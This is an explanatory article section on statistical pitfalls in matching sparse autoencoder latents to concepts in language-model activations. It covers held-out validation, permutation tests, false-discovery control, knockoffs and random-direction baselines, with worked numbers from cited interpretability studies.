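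The dictionaries for Google's Gemma 3 models have about 65,000 latents, so trying nine cutoffs on each gives about 590,000 candidates. This raises the expected best *Z* from 4.3 to at most 4.8, and probably less, because neighbouring cutoffs on the same latent give similar scores. With 100 independent examples, the best chance MCC would rise from about 0.43 to at most 0.48. But the animal dataset alone has 30 entities with 100 sentences each. With 3,000 independent positives and as many negatives, the best chance MCC would be about 0.06, with or without the extra cutoffs.

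MAxBench uses the MCC only to select latents. The benchmark score comes from steering the model by changing its activations and judging the text it then writes. An unrelated latent whose MCC is high by chance should steer the model badly, so sampling luck in the selection would lower the SAE's benchmark score. Appapogu and colleagues tune the steering settings on five prompts and test on five others, but their tables of test scores report each method at the number of directions that gave the highest mean score. If that mean was computed on the test prompts, methods that can use 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 directions had a small advantage over those restricted to one.

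### How established protocols choose and score

Gao and colleagues defined their probe score, the measure they used for 61 classification tasks, as a single minimum:

$$\min_{i,\,w,\,b}\; E\left[-y\log\sigma(w z_i + b) - (1-y)\log\left(1-\sigma(w z_i + b)\right)\right]$$

Here *y* is the label, *z<sub>i</sub>* is the value of latent *i*, and σ is the logistic function, which turns a number into a probability. The formula minimizes a single expected loss over the latent, the weight *w* and the offset *b* together, so, as written, the latent is chosen and scored on the same data.

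How much this matters depends on the number of examples. Fitting a one-variable classifier to an unrelated latent lowers the average loss by about *Z*²/2*n*, where *n* is the number of examples. The largest *Z*² among *N* latents is about 2 ln *N*, so

$$\text{chance improvement in loss} \approx \frac{\ln N}{n}$$

With 16 million latents and 1,000 examples, the chance improvement in loss is about 0.017, compared with a loss of 0.69 for guessing on balanced labels. With 100 examples, the chance improvement is about 0.17, which would look like a moderately good match.

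The formula also helps in judging Gao and colleagues' conclusions from the score. They found that wider dictionaries generally had lower losses and that SAE latents did better than individual entries of the activation. Both comparisons favour the side with more candidates, but with 1,000 examples, making a dictionary a thousand times wider lowers the chance loss by only 0.007. They also found that the score improved throughout training. The number of latents doesn't change during training, so the selection effect probably doesn't explain that result.

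For each of 35 tasks, SAEBench uses 4,000 examples for training and 1,000 for testing. Karvonen and colleagues choose the latent and fit its classifier on the training examples alone, then measure accuracy on the test examples. An accuracy of 0.80 on 1,000 independent examples has a margin of error of about 0.025. The protocol includes one small hidden search, between mean and maximum pooling. Karvonen and colleagues kept the mean because its accuracy was slightly higher. The search can hardly have changed the ranking of dictionaries much, because there were only two options and the same choice applied to every dictionary.

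Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, used 113 datasets to test whether SAEs help to detect concepts in a model's activations. Their main experiments used Gemma-2-9B. For each dataset, they chose the 16 or 128 latents with the largest mean differences on the training examples and fitted a classifier to them. They then imagined a practitioner who picks, from several kinds of classifier, the one with the best AUROC on validation data and reports its AUROC on the test set. They measured an SAE's value by how much this test score changed when the practitioner could also use SAE classifiers. The test sets had at least 100 examples and 1,945 on average.

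With plenty of balanced training data, the practitioner picked an SAE classifier for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average test performance fell slightly. A practitioner who had instead picked the best SAE by its test score could have concluded that SAEs help, a mistake Kantamneni and colleagues warn against. Their own study has a milder form of this problem, because they narrowed down the dictionaries by comparing average test AUROC across the datasets, and kept the least sparse one at each of three widths. But luck has little effect on a choice averaged over 113 datasets, and any effect would have favoured the SAEs, so it can't explain their finding that SAEs gave no consistent advantage.

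### Leakage between the sets

A test set can contain some of the selection set's luck even when no example appears in both. Web text is full of near-copies, such as syndicated news stories and reposted product descriptions. If a share *q* of the test passages are near-copies of selection passages with the same labels, the chance winner with an AUROC of 0.78 will have an expected test AUROC of

$$0.5 + 0.28\,q$$

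With 20 per cent copies, this is 0.56, and with 50 per cent it is 0.64. More test passages would not help if the share of copies stayed the same. The researcher has to remove near-duplicates before splitting the data, or keep each group of copies in the same set.

Shared templates cause a similar problem. Programming files often open with a standard licence notice, which a latent can recognise without responding to the language of the code. Karvonen and colleagues drop the first 150 characters of each file in their code dataset, in what they call a "crude attempt" to avoid these headers. In the MAxBench data, a hundred sentences describe a lion and a hundred describe Egypt. If a researcher divided the sentences at random, every animal would appear in both the selection set and the test set. A latent that responded to only some of the animals would then do equally well on both sets, and the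 test would not reveal its failure on other animals.

The solution is to split the data by whatever repeats, such as a document, author, template or entity. Appapogu and colleagues build ten splits this way for concepts with categories. Five leave out a whole category, such as reptiles, and five leave out individual entities from across the categories. They use the splits to test whether a method can find a concept from an incomplete list of its members, but the same kind of split would also suit testing a single latent.

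Repetition also makes a dataset effectively smaller. If the examples come in groups of *g*, and two examples from the same group have correlation ρ, the effective number of independent examples is roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (g-1)\rho}$$

For 3,000 sentences in groups of 100, the effective sample size is about 275 if the within-group correlation ρ is 0.1, and about 59 if ρ is 0.5. The correlation differs between latents and is likely to be high for those that respond to one particular entity. Chance scores calculated from the raw number of sentences can therefore be much too low.

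A researcher who sees a disappointing test score, changes the pooling rule and tests again has made the test set part of the search. Public benchmarks have this problem on a larger scale, because developers adjust their methods after seeing the results. Researchers can reduce this problem by keeping a further set of examples that no one scores until the method is final.

### How many positives a rare concept needs

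Recall depends only on the positives, which are scarce when the concept is rare. The table gives the 95 per cent confidence interval for the recall of a latent that catches 80 per cent of the positives in the test set. The intervals use Wilson's method, which works reasonably well for small samples. The last column gives the number of random passages a researcher would have to label to find as many positives as the test set contains, if one passage in 10,000 mentions the concept.

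| Positives in the test set | Caught by the latent | 95% interval for recall | Passages to label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 0.49 to 0.94 | 100,000 |
| 50 | 40 | 0.67 to 0.89 | 500,000 |
| 100 | 80 | 0.71 to 0.87 | 1 million |
| 250 | 200 | 0.75 to 0.84 | 2.5 million |

With ten positives, the test can't distinguish a latent that misses half of the concept from one that misses almost none of it. The confidence interval for recall becomes narrow enough to be useful somewhere between 50 and 100 positives, and halving its width takes about four times as many. If a latent catches all *n*₁ positives, its true recall could still be as low as about 1 − 3/*n*₁, or 0.94 for 50 positives. The selection and tuning sets need their own positives in addition to those in the test set.

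Most researchers can't label a million passages, so they find positives in other ways, and each way changes what recall means. If they search for the word "bridge", recall on the passages they find is weak evidence of how often the latent fires on passages that describe a bridge without naming it. Collecting passages on which the latent fires is worse, because the positives it misses never enter the test set and its recall will look close to perfect.

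### Replication in a retrained dictionary

Testing the latent on new examples still uses the same dictionary. A further check is to train a second SAE on the same activations from a different random seed, the number that sets its starting weights, and see whether the latent appears again.

Many latents do not reappear when an SAE is retrained with a different seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. They matched the latents of the two dictionaries one to one to maximize average cosine similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each. By this measure, the two dictionaries shared 42 per cent of their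 32,000 latents for Pythia 160M and 30 per cent of their 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B.

Even across nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35 per cent of a dictionary's latents had no partner in any of the other eight. The overlap between dictionaries fell as they became wider and rose with longer training. It was higher for SAEs trained with a penalty on the total size of the values than for SAEs that keep the *k* largest.

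Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, report more stability, although they varied the dictionary size and training data instead of the seed. They worked with embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70 per cent of the features in their dictionaries of about 4,000 latents had matches in every larger dictionary, up to 131,000 latents. Pairs of dictionaries trained on different kinds of text shared between 26 and 59 per cent of their features. Peng et al. theorize that an SAE learns the most common features first and adds rarer ones as it grows.

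Paulo and Belrose found that latents without a partner in any other dictionary tended to fire less often, although some frequent latents also lacked partners. Failure to replicate in another dictionary is therefore weak evidence against a match, especially for a rare concept. For example, one unshared latent fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Given a description of this latent, another language model predicted where it fired with an accuracy of 0.865, but the latent paired with it in the other dictionary had a cosine similarity of only about 0.10.

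A successful replication is informative only if the researcher carries the chosen latent over to the second dictionary. Finding another high score by repeating the best-match search there is not confirmation, because the new search covers just as many candidates. If the best of a million unrelated latents in the first dictionary has an AUROC of 0.78, the best of another million in the second will have a similar score, and the two latents may have nothing in common except that they were selected using the same labels.

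It is sounder to find the latent's partner using only the weights, not the labels, and then score the partner on new examples. Finding the nearest direction in the second dictionary is also a search, but it is unlikely to find a close match by chance. In the 768 dimensions of Pythia's activations, the nearest of 32,000 random directions would have a cosine of about 0.15 with the latent, far below the threshold of 0.7. Paulo and Belrose found that the share of replicated latents barely changed when they took the nearest latent instead of the one-to-one partner.

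New examples are still necessary even if the match replicates in a second dictionary. The latent for semicolons, which matched the bridge passages by luck, might well have a similar latent in the second dictionary. On the original ten passages, that latent would fire on the same semicolons and get the same score. The replication would confirm that the SAE reliably learns a latent for semicolons, but it wouldn't be evidence that either latent represents bridges.

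The two dictionaries also have to be independent. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope, Google's earlier release for the Gemma 2 models, started from the same random seed. Agreement between two of those dictionaries may partly reflect the shared seed.

### What new examples leave unchanged

Even a split with no leakage and thousands of positives removes only sampling luck. The random direction that separated the two clouds with an AUROC of 0.74 would score about the same on all three sets, and latents that respond to the token "bridge" or to travel writing would also keep their scores on new passages from the same sources. The held-out passages in SAE-Audit have the same limitation.

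## Testing the whole search at once: permuted labels and false-discovery control

Held-out validation divides the labelled examples into two or three sets, which is expensive when the concept is rare. A permutation test lets the search use all of them. It measures how high the best score climbs when the labels have no connection to the passages:

1. Run the best-match search with the real labels and record the best score.
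2. Shuffle the labels among the passages, keeping the number of positives the same.
3. Repeat the whole search over every latent and record only the best score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, for example 1,000.
5. Count the shuffles whose best score is at least as high as the real one.

If *B* is the number of shuffles and *b* is the count from step 5, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + b}{B + 1}$$

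*SeqMaestro* (2026), which looks for patterns in DNA and RNA sequences, uses this formula with AUROC as the score. The added ones count the real labelling as one of the shuffles. If no latent is related to the labels, the real best score is equally likely to have any rank among the *B* + 1 scores, so a p-value of 0.05 or less occurs at most 5 per cent of the time.

There are only 210 ways to choose four positives from the ten bridge passages, so every shuffle can be checked. For the latent in the table, 15 of the 210 give an AUROC of at least 0.79. If a researcher had picked that latent in advance, the p-value would be 15/210, or 0.07. If the search had covered 40 latents with the same set of values, arranged over the passages in unrelated ways, the best AUROC would be at least 0.79 in roughly 95 per cent of the shuffles.

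Shuffling the labels leaves the latents' values unchanged, so two latents that fire together still do so in every shuffle and get nearly the same score. Shuffling also preserves dead latents, ties and skewed values. The test therefore doesn't need an estimate of the effective number of latents or a normal approximation.

Every choice that depends on the labels has to be repeated for each shuffle. *Interpretable machine learning predicts Parkinson's disease severity* (2026), a brain-imaging study, reran its entire procedure, including the tuning of its settings, for each of 200 shuffles. Similarly, a search that tries nine cutoffs per latent has to try all nine in every shuffle. The language model and the SAE run only once, which limits the added computation. For AUROC, each latent's ranking of the passages also stays fixed, and a shuffle changes only which ranks belong to positives.

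### Shuffling passages, not tokens

Suppose a researcher has 100 passages of 500 tokens each, 50 of the passages are about bridges, and every token gets the label of its passage. Shuffling the 50,000 token labels would mix positives and negatives within every passage, whereas in the real data all tokens in a passage share one label.

The resulting chance level is far too low. If two tokens from the same passage have a correlation of 0.1, the formula for repeated examples gives an effective sample of about 980 tokens. The token shuffle treats all 50,000 as independent, so the standard deviation of its scores is about one-seventh of what it should be. An unrelated latent would typically score about seven of these standard deviations from the average, further than the shuffle predicts for the best of a million unrelated latents.

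The shuffle should therefore move whole passages, or whole groups if several passages share an author or template. *Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026), which trains classifiers on the internal states of language models, applied one random relabelling to all items in a scenario and drew a new one for each scenario. Grouping can leave few possible shuffles. With six documents, three of them positive, there are only 20 arrangements, so the p-value cannot fall below 0.05.

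### A case with 200 shuffles

In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) ran a permutation test on a dictionary of about 32,000 latents for Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct, a small chat model. They gave the model 20 introspective prompts, such as a question about what fascinates it, and 20 practical ones, such as a request for a recipe, and sampled 100 answers to each. They then compared 1,633 introspective answers that used words like "consciousness" with 1,994 practical answers that did not. They scored each latent by the difference between its mean values in the two groups.

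In each of 200 shuffles, they assigned answers to the groups at random and recorded the largest difference for any latent. These maxima averaged 1.43, with 95 per cent of them between 0.60 and 3.34. The maximum with the real assignment was 31.55, which no shuffle reached. The p-value is therefore 1/201, just under 0.005, the lowest possible with 200 shuffles.

The latent with the difference of 31.55 was only 15th in the paper's ranking. The top-ranked latent, which Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen labelled "philosophy-of-mind", had a difference of 11.87. They ranked latents by a different score, which divides by the spread of the differences across latents. Random labels shrink that spread and so inflate the shuffled scores, which is why they used the raw difference for the test. They note that this mismatch does not invalidate the test, because the test compares a maximum with other maxima. But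 the p-value supports only the claim that some latent separates the two groups of answers. For the top-ranked latent, the number to compare with the shuffled maxima is 11.87, which is also well above 3.34.

Shuffling individual answers instead of whole prompts is a weakness because, as the paper says elsewhere, answers to the same prompt are not independent. If two answers to one prompt had a correlation of 0.5, shuffling whole prompts would produce differences about seven times as large, averaging roughly 10 and reaching about 24. The maximum of 31.55 would still be above that range, but the top-ranked latent's 11.87 would fall within it.

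Raw differences also favour latents with large values, which can hide a latent that matches better but has smaller values. To correct for this, *SeqMaestro* converts each score into a p-value using the same latent's shuffled scores, takes the smallest p-value in each shuffle, and compares the real p-values with those minima.

### Family-wise error and false discovery rate

A search can also report every latent that passes a threshold, instead of only the best match. Donoho and Jin (2015), in *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, retell the statistician John Tukey's story of a young scientist who runs 250 tests and is excited that 11 are significant at the 5 per cent level. A senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5. At the same level, a search over a million unrelated latents would produce 50,000 matches by chance.

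Researchers commonly limit false matches by controlling one of two error rates. The *family-wise error rate* is the probability of declaring at least one unrelated latent to be associated with the concept. The *false discovery rate* is the average share of unrelated latents among those declared associated, counted as zero when no latents are declared.

The Bonferroni rule keeps the family-wise error rate at or below α by requiring each p-value to be at most α/*N*, where *N* is the number of tests. For a million latents and α = 0.05, the limit is 5 × 10<sup>−8</sup>, or a *Z* of about 5.3. The rule holds for any correlation between the latents, but it counts duplicates as separate tests, which makes it stricter than necessary. A threshold that only 5 per cent of the shuffled maxima exceed also limits the family-wise error rate to 5 per cent, and it is lower than the Bonferroni threshold when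 many latents are correlated.

The Benjamini–Hochberg rule limits the false discovery rate. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last rank *r* at which the p-value is at most α*r*/*N*, and declares all the latents up to that rank. Here is an example with ten latents and α = 0.05:

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p-value | 0.0004 | 0.003 | 0.016 | 0.019 | 0.024 | 0.045 | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.83 |
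| Benjamini–Hochberg limit | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.015 | 0.020 | 0.025 | 0.030 | 0.035 | 0.040 | 0.045 | 0.050 |

Without a correction, six latents are significant. Bonferroni applies the limit of 0.005 to all ten and keeps two. Benjamini–Hochberg keeps five, because rank 5 is the last rank whose p-value is within its limit. It keeps the latent at rank 3 even though that latent's p-value is above its own limit.

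A simulation in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (2026) illustrates the trade-off between false discoveries and missed changes. Five of its 20 variables had changed. Uncorrected tests found nearly all the real changes, but 26 per cent of the changes they reported were false. Bonferroni correction reduced that share to 0.1 per cent but found only 61 per cent of the real changes. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure found 91 per cent of them, with a false discovery rate of 4.8 per cent.

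The guarantee for Benjamini–Hochberg holds when the tests are independent, and for some kinds of positive correlation. It can fail for correlated two-sided tests on normal variables, which count both positive and negative associations, although statisticians had long believed it held there too. *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR* (Dobriban, 2026) gives an example in which the false discovery rate slightly exceeds the nominal level of 0.01, at just above 0.0104. Researchers who want a guarantee under any correlation can divide α by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*N*, which is about 14 for a million latents.

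### A list of 500 concepts

Studies often search for many concepts and report how many the dictionary contains. Suppose a researcher has labels for 500 concepts, with 200 positives and 200 negatives for each, and counts a concept as present if its best latent has an AUROC above some cutoff. The table shows what to expect if the dictionary has a million independent latents, none related to any of the concepts.

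| AUROC cutoff | Chance that one concept passes | Concepts declared present out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.63 | 95% | about 470 |
| 0.64 | 41% | about 200 |
| 0.65 | 8% | about 40 |
| 0.66 | 1% | 5 or 6 |
| 0.67 | 0.1% | fewer than 1 |

Raising the cutoff from 0.64 to 0.66 reduces chance matches from two fifths of the list to about one per cent. A cutoff borrowed from a study with more examples or a narrower dictionary could therefore fill the list with chance matches.

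Suppose the researcher instead runs a permutation test for each concept and declares a match whenever the p-value is at most 0.05. If the dictionary contains none of the 500 concepts, about 25 will pass by chance. If it contains 300 of them and the search finds them all, about 10 of the other 200 will pass by chance, so about 3 per cent of the 310 declared matches will be false. If it contains only 20 and the search finds them all, about 24 of the other 480 will pass by chance, so more than half of the declared matches will be false.

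Applying the Benjamini–Hochberg rule to the 500 p-values adjusts for this difference, but it requires many shuffles. With 200 shuffles, no p-value can be below 0.005. The rule's limit for the *r*-th smallest p-value is 0.0001 × *r*, so no concept would pass unless at least 50 tied at the minimum. Reaching 0.0001, the limit for the smallest p-value, takes 9,999 shuffles, and *SeqMaestro* uses 100,000.

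A stricter option is to shuffle the labels across passages, keeping each passage's 500 labels together, and record the single best score across all concepts and latents. This preserves the overlap between concepts such as "bridge" and "river", and it controls the chance of any false match in the whole list. The search then has 500 million candidates instead of one million, which raises the limit √(2 ln *N*) from 5.3 to 6.3, equivalent to raising the AUROC limit from about 0.65 to 0.68.

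### Knockoffs

The tests so far consider each latent separately. If one latent tracks positive sentiment, every latent that tends to fire alongside it will also be associated with sentiment. Model-X knockoffs, a method from statistics, test whether a latent carries information about the label beyond what the other latents provide:

1. For each latent, generate an artificial variable, its knockoff, without using the labels. The knockoffs have to be such that swapping any latents with their own knockoffs would leave the joint distribution of all the variables unchanged.
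2. Fit one model that predicts the label from the latents and the knockoffs together.
3. For each latent *j*, calculate *W<sub>j</sub>*, the importance of the latent in the model minus the importance of its knockoff.
4. Choose the smallest threshold *t* that satisfies the inequality below, and keep the latents with *W<sub>j</sub>* ≥ *t*.

$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le q$$

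The target *q* is the false discovery rate the researcher will accept. A latent that adds nothing is interchangeable with its knockoff, so its *W* is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of latents with *W* ≤ −*t* therefore estimates how many such latents have *W* ≥ *t*.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied this to an SAE with 32,768 latents on layer 3 of Pythia-70M, a very small language model. The data were 4,096 sentences from film reviews, labelled positive or negative. Because the method has to estimate how all the latents vary together, Enkhbayar kept only the 512 with the highest average activity. The model was a logistic regression with a penalty on the total size of its weights, and the importance of a variable was the absolute value of its weight. With *q* = 0.1, the threshold was 0.158, and 129 of the 512 latents passed it. The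 inequality implies that at most 11 latents had a *W* of −0.158 or lower.

The selection by activity did not use the labels, so it did not favour latents that happened to match them. But it left out more than 98 per cent of the dictionary, including rarely firing latents that may match a concept closely, as Enkhbayar acknowledges.

The more serious problem is that the paper drew the knockoffs from a normal distribution with the means and covariances of the real latents, while claiming to assume no normality. SAE latents are far from normal. One of the ten highest-scoring latents was zero on 95 per cent of the sentences, whereas a normally distributed knockoff is almost never exactly zero and is often negative. Swapping the two would be easy to detect, so the condition in step 1 fails and the 10 per cent guarantee does not apply. The true false discovery rate could be higher or lower. One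 could check by generating artificial labels from a few known latents and counting how many others the procedure selects.

Enkhbayar also concludes that about 75 per cent of the latents tested carry no information about sentiment, but this doesn't follow from their failing the test. The test may have missed weak effects. It may also have missed latents that match sentiment well but have near-copies, because a latent adds no information to an identical one. An SAE that splits sentiment over several similar latents could therefore do badly on this test even if each of them predicts sentiment well.

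### Significance and the size of the association

A significant result means that the association between a latent and a concept is probably not zero. With enough data, this is true of almost every pairing of a latent with a concept, which is the main objection to relying on significance. For example, passages about bridges differ from other passages in their length, place names and vocabulary, and a latent that responds slightly to any of these will be associated with the bridge label.

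Geometry alone can produce such associations. In the earlier example, the centres of the two clouds are 10 standard deviations apart. A random direction in 2,304 dimensions whose cosine with the concept direction is 0.021, one standard deviation above zero, would have an AUROC of about 0.56, which is useless for detecting the concept. But with 1,400 positives and 1,400 negatives, it would pass the Bonferroni limit for a million latents about half the time. A direction with an AUROC of 0.51 would pass equally often with about 47,000 of each. Donoho and Jin describe a similar situation in genetics, where the hope of finding one gene responsible for each common disease gave way to the hypothesis that many genes each have a small effect.

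Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, searched 24,576 latents for ones that fire differently when GPT-2 small fails at a simple task. In each of 300 prompts, one person gives an object to another, and the model has to supply the recipient's name, which it failed to do on 61 prompts. After a Holm correction, a slightly more powerful version of Bonferroni, 146 latents were significant. With so few prompts, a latent's mean activation had to differ by roughly 0.7 standard deviations between failures and successes to pass. With 30,000 prompts and the same failure rate, a difference of about 0.07 would have been enough, so the number of significant latents depends on the sample size as well as the contents of the dictionary.

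A large effect doesn't prove a good match either. The strongest latent in Moghadasi and Ghaderi's search differed by 2.93 standard deviations between failures and successes. Its published label concerns cryptographic keys, and it fired almost only when the object in the prompt was "the keys". The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts with that object, compared with 19 of the other 255. The latent was tracking a word that coincided with failure, so the labels were confounded. When they removed the latent's contribution from the activations, accuracy on the 45 prompts fell from 6.7 to 4.4 per cent. Without those prompts, only five latents were significant. They repeated the search with four other sets of random prompts, and this latent did not rank first in any of them.

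Ranking latents by strength of statistical evidence can also put less influential ones first. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, used Benjamini–Hochberg tests to select 39 latents for a task in which Gemma-2-9B names the language spoken in a country. For the prompt about Turkey, zeroing the top-ranked latent barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while zeroing the 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. They chose this example after seeing the results, but across four models, latents selected by estimated effect on the output changed the output more than those selected by correlation or rank tests.

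To claim a good match, researchers have to choose a minimum strength of association, such as an AUROC of 0.8, and test whether the latent exceeds it. They can do this with a confidence interval from held-out data. With 200 positives and 200 negatives, a latent with a held-out AUROC of 0.85 has an interval of about 0.81 to 0.89, which lies entirely above 0.8. Shuffled labels can't provide this test, because their scores show only what to expect when there is no association.

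## Random directions as the comparison

To measure coverage luck, researchers keep the real labels, replace the latents with an equal number of random directions, repeat the search, and compare the two best scores. New data and shuffled labels cannot expose coverage luck, because a random direction that points partly along a concept really is associated with the labels.

### Why a random direction can detect a concept

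Let $\bar{x}_1$ be the average activation of passages with the concept and $\bar{x}_0$ the average of the others. The difference, $v = \bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_0$, is the concept's shift. A direction *r* of length 1 gives each passage the value *r·x*, so the two groups' averages along it differ by *r·v*. Dividing by the standard deviation of the values within each group gives the separation:

$$\Delta(r) = \frac{r \cdot v}{\sqrt{r^{\top}\Sigma\, r}}$$

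Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations within each group, which we assume for simplicity is the same for both. If the values are normally distributed, the AUROC is Φ(Δ/√2), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

If the activations have the same standard deviation *s* in every direction, the separation depends only on the cosine between the direction and the shift:

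$$\Delta(r) = \frac{\|v\|}{s}\,\cos(r, v)$$

A random direction is almost never exactly perpendicular to the shift, so it nearly always preserves some of the separation. In the earlier example of two clouds whose centres are 10 standard deviations apart, a cosine of 0.074 with the shift gives an AUROC of 0.70. That is an angle of almost 86 degrees, yet in 2,304 dimensions only about 185 in a million random directions are at least that close to the shift.

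The highest cosine among *N* random directions is about E[max *Z*]/√*D*, so the best separation is

$$\Delta_{\text{best}} \approx \frac{\|v\|}{s}\cdot\frac{E[\max Z_i]}{\sqrt{D}}$$

The table gives the resulting AUROC in 2,304 dimensions for three concepts, which differ in how far apart the groups are along the concept's own direction.

| Random directions | 5 standard deviations | 10 standard deviations | 20 standard deviations |
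|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| 65,000 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| 1 million | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| 16 million | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.94 |

A wider dictionary raises the best score slowly. For the middle concept, reaching an AUROC of 0.90 would take about 10<sup>18</sup> random directions. The separation between a concept's groups has a much larger effect. All three concepts in the table are easy to separate, with an AUROC above 0.999 along their own direction. When the groups are only 2 standard deviations apart, the AUROC is 0.92 along the concept's own direction, but the best of a million random directions reaches only 0.56. Coverage luck is therefore most likely for concepts that stand out strongly in the activations. It also increases when the activations occupy few dimensions.

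### Early comparisons with random directions

The comparison is older than SAEs. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that they found no distinction between individual units of image classifiers and random combinations of units. They collected the images that produced the highest values along each direction and judged by eye whether the images had something in common. This test is lenient because the images with the highest values along any direction are likely to share some property.

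Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, replaced the visual judgement with a score. They used images labelled for 1,197 concepts, most of them marked pixel by pixel. For each unit, they set a threshold that its activation exceeded at 0.5 per cent of image locations. They then divided the area where the activation above this threshold overlapped with the concept by the total area that either covered. They counted a unit as a detector if this ratio was above 0.04, which corresponds to an F1 of only 0.08.

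Zhou and colleagues then rotated the layer's axes at random. Rotation preserves all the layer's information and its number of directions, so if concepts could be found equally well along any direction, the rotated axes should have matched as many concepts as the original units. They found that rotation could destroy the matches without reducing the layer's ability to classify images, so by this measure the original units matched concepts better than random directions did.

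In 2018, Been Kim and colleagues introduced concept activation vectors, directions learned from examples. They trained a linear classifier to separate images of a concept, such as stripes, from random images, and took the vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. Since a classifier will find some boundary between any two sets of images, they repeated the training with many random sets and compared the concept vectors with vectors learned from random images alone. This control is closer to shuffled labels than to random directions, because it applies the same fitting procedure to meaningless groups.

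### Matching the random dictionary to the trained one

A random dictionary is a fair comparison only if it has the same opportunities as the trained one:

1. Count the latents that fire on the kind of text in the labelled examples, and draw that many random directions.
2. Subtract the same average activation before computing values along the directions.
3. Give the random directions the same range of firing rates as the latents, using unlabelled text.
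4. Pool the values over tokens in the same way.
5. Run the same search on the same selection set, and score the winner on the same test set.
6. Repeat with several random dictionaries, and compare the results concept by concept.

Firing rates matter most for precision, recall and F1. Suppose a concept appears in 10 per cent of passages and a random direction separates the groups by one standard deviation, about as well as the best of a million does for the middle concept above. Its scores depend heavily on where the researcher sets the threshold:

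| Share of passages on which the direction fires | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 50% | 0.16 | 0.82 | 0.27 |

If the random directions fired on 1 per cent of passages and the SAE's latents on 10 per cent, the SAE could have three times the F1 without having better directions.

*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows the same problem in a different comparison. It classed latents as novel if the tokens on which they fired overlapped little with those of latents in a reference SAE. The novel latents had median firing rates of 0.8 to 1.0 per cent, compared with 2.5 per cent or more for the shared ones. Rare latents overlap little even by chance, and a null matched for firing rate accounted for a substantial part of the apparent novelty. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) compares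 each candidate latent with others from the same trained dictionary that fire about as often. This tests whether the candidate stands out among latents, but not whether the dictionary does better than random directions.

Random directions and SAE latents can fire at different rates even under the same threshold rule. In an SAE that keeps the *k* largest values per token, whether a latent fires depends on the other latents' values, and training adapts the latents to this. Under the same rule, random directions that point towards the average activation or along high-variance axes can fire on most tokens, while others never fire. Separate thresholds, like those of Zhou and colleagues, match the rates exactly but remove the dependence between directions. A sensible approach is to report both versions, or to use AUROC, which needs no threshold, on the values before the sparsity step.

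Any other processing also has to be the same for the SAE and the random dictionary. Yang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching*, used an SAE with 131,072 latents to match equivalent terms across databases, and gave more weight to latents that fire on few terms. They measured success by mean reciprocal rank, the average of one divided by the rank of the correct match. For Russian and English terms, the SAE scored 0.765 with the weighting and 0.252 without it. A random dictionary of the same width and sparsity scored 0.542 with the weighting. Comparing the weighted random dictionary with the unweighted SAE would have made the random dictionary look twice as good, but with both weighted, the SAE did better on all 14 of the paper's main measures.

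Simple preprocessing can also strengthen a baseline. Yang and colleagues scored 0.650 when they matched Chinese and English terms using the model's activations directly. Subtracting the average and removing the axis of greatest variance raised the score to 0.760, slightly above the SAE's 0.754.

### Uniform and covariance-matched directions

Korznikov and colleagues drew some random directions uniformly and made others *covariance-matched*, so that they follow the variances of real activations. The choice matters for language models because directions common to all inputs dominate their activations, according to earlier findings cited by Yang and colleagues.

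To draw a covariance-matched direction, a researcher can take a large sample of activations, subtract the sample's average from each one, multiply each result by its own random normal number, and add up the products.

To see the difference, suppose activations have 2,304 independent axes, and the standard deviation is three times as large on 100 of them as on the rest. A rare concept shifts activations along a single axis by five times that axis's standard deviation. The best of a million random directions would then have the following AUROC:

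| Axis of the concept's shift | Uniform directions | Covariance-matched directions |
|---|---|---|
| One of the 100 high-variance axes | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| One of the 2,204 low-variance axes | 0.62 | 0.57 |

The high-variance axes account for 29 per cent of the variance in values along a typical uniform direction and 79 per cent along a covariance-matched one. Covariance matching therefore makes the null stricter for concepts on those axes but more lenient for other concepts. Researchers usually don't know in advance which kind of concept they have, so it is safest to search both sets of directions together, which doubles the number of candidates but barely raises the chance level.

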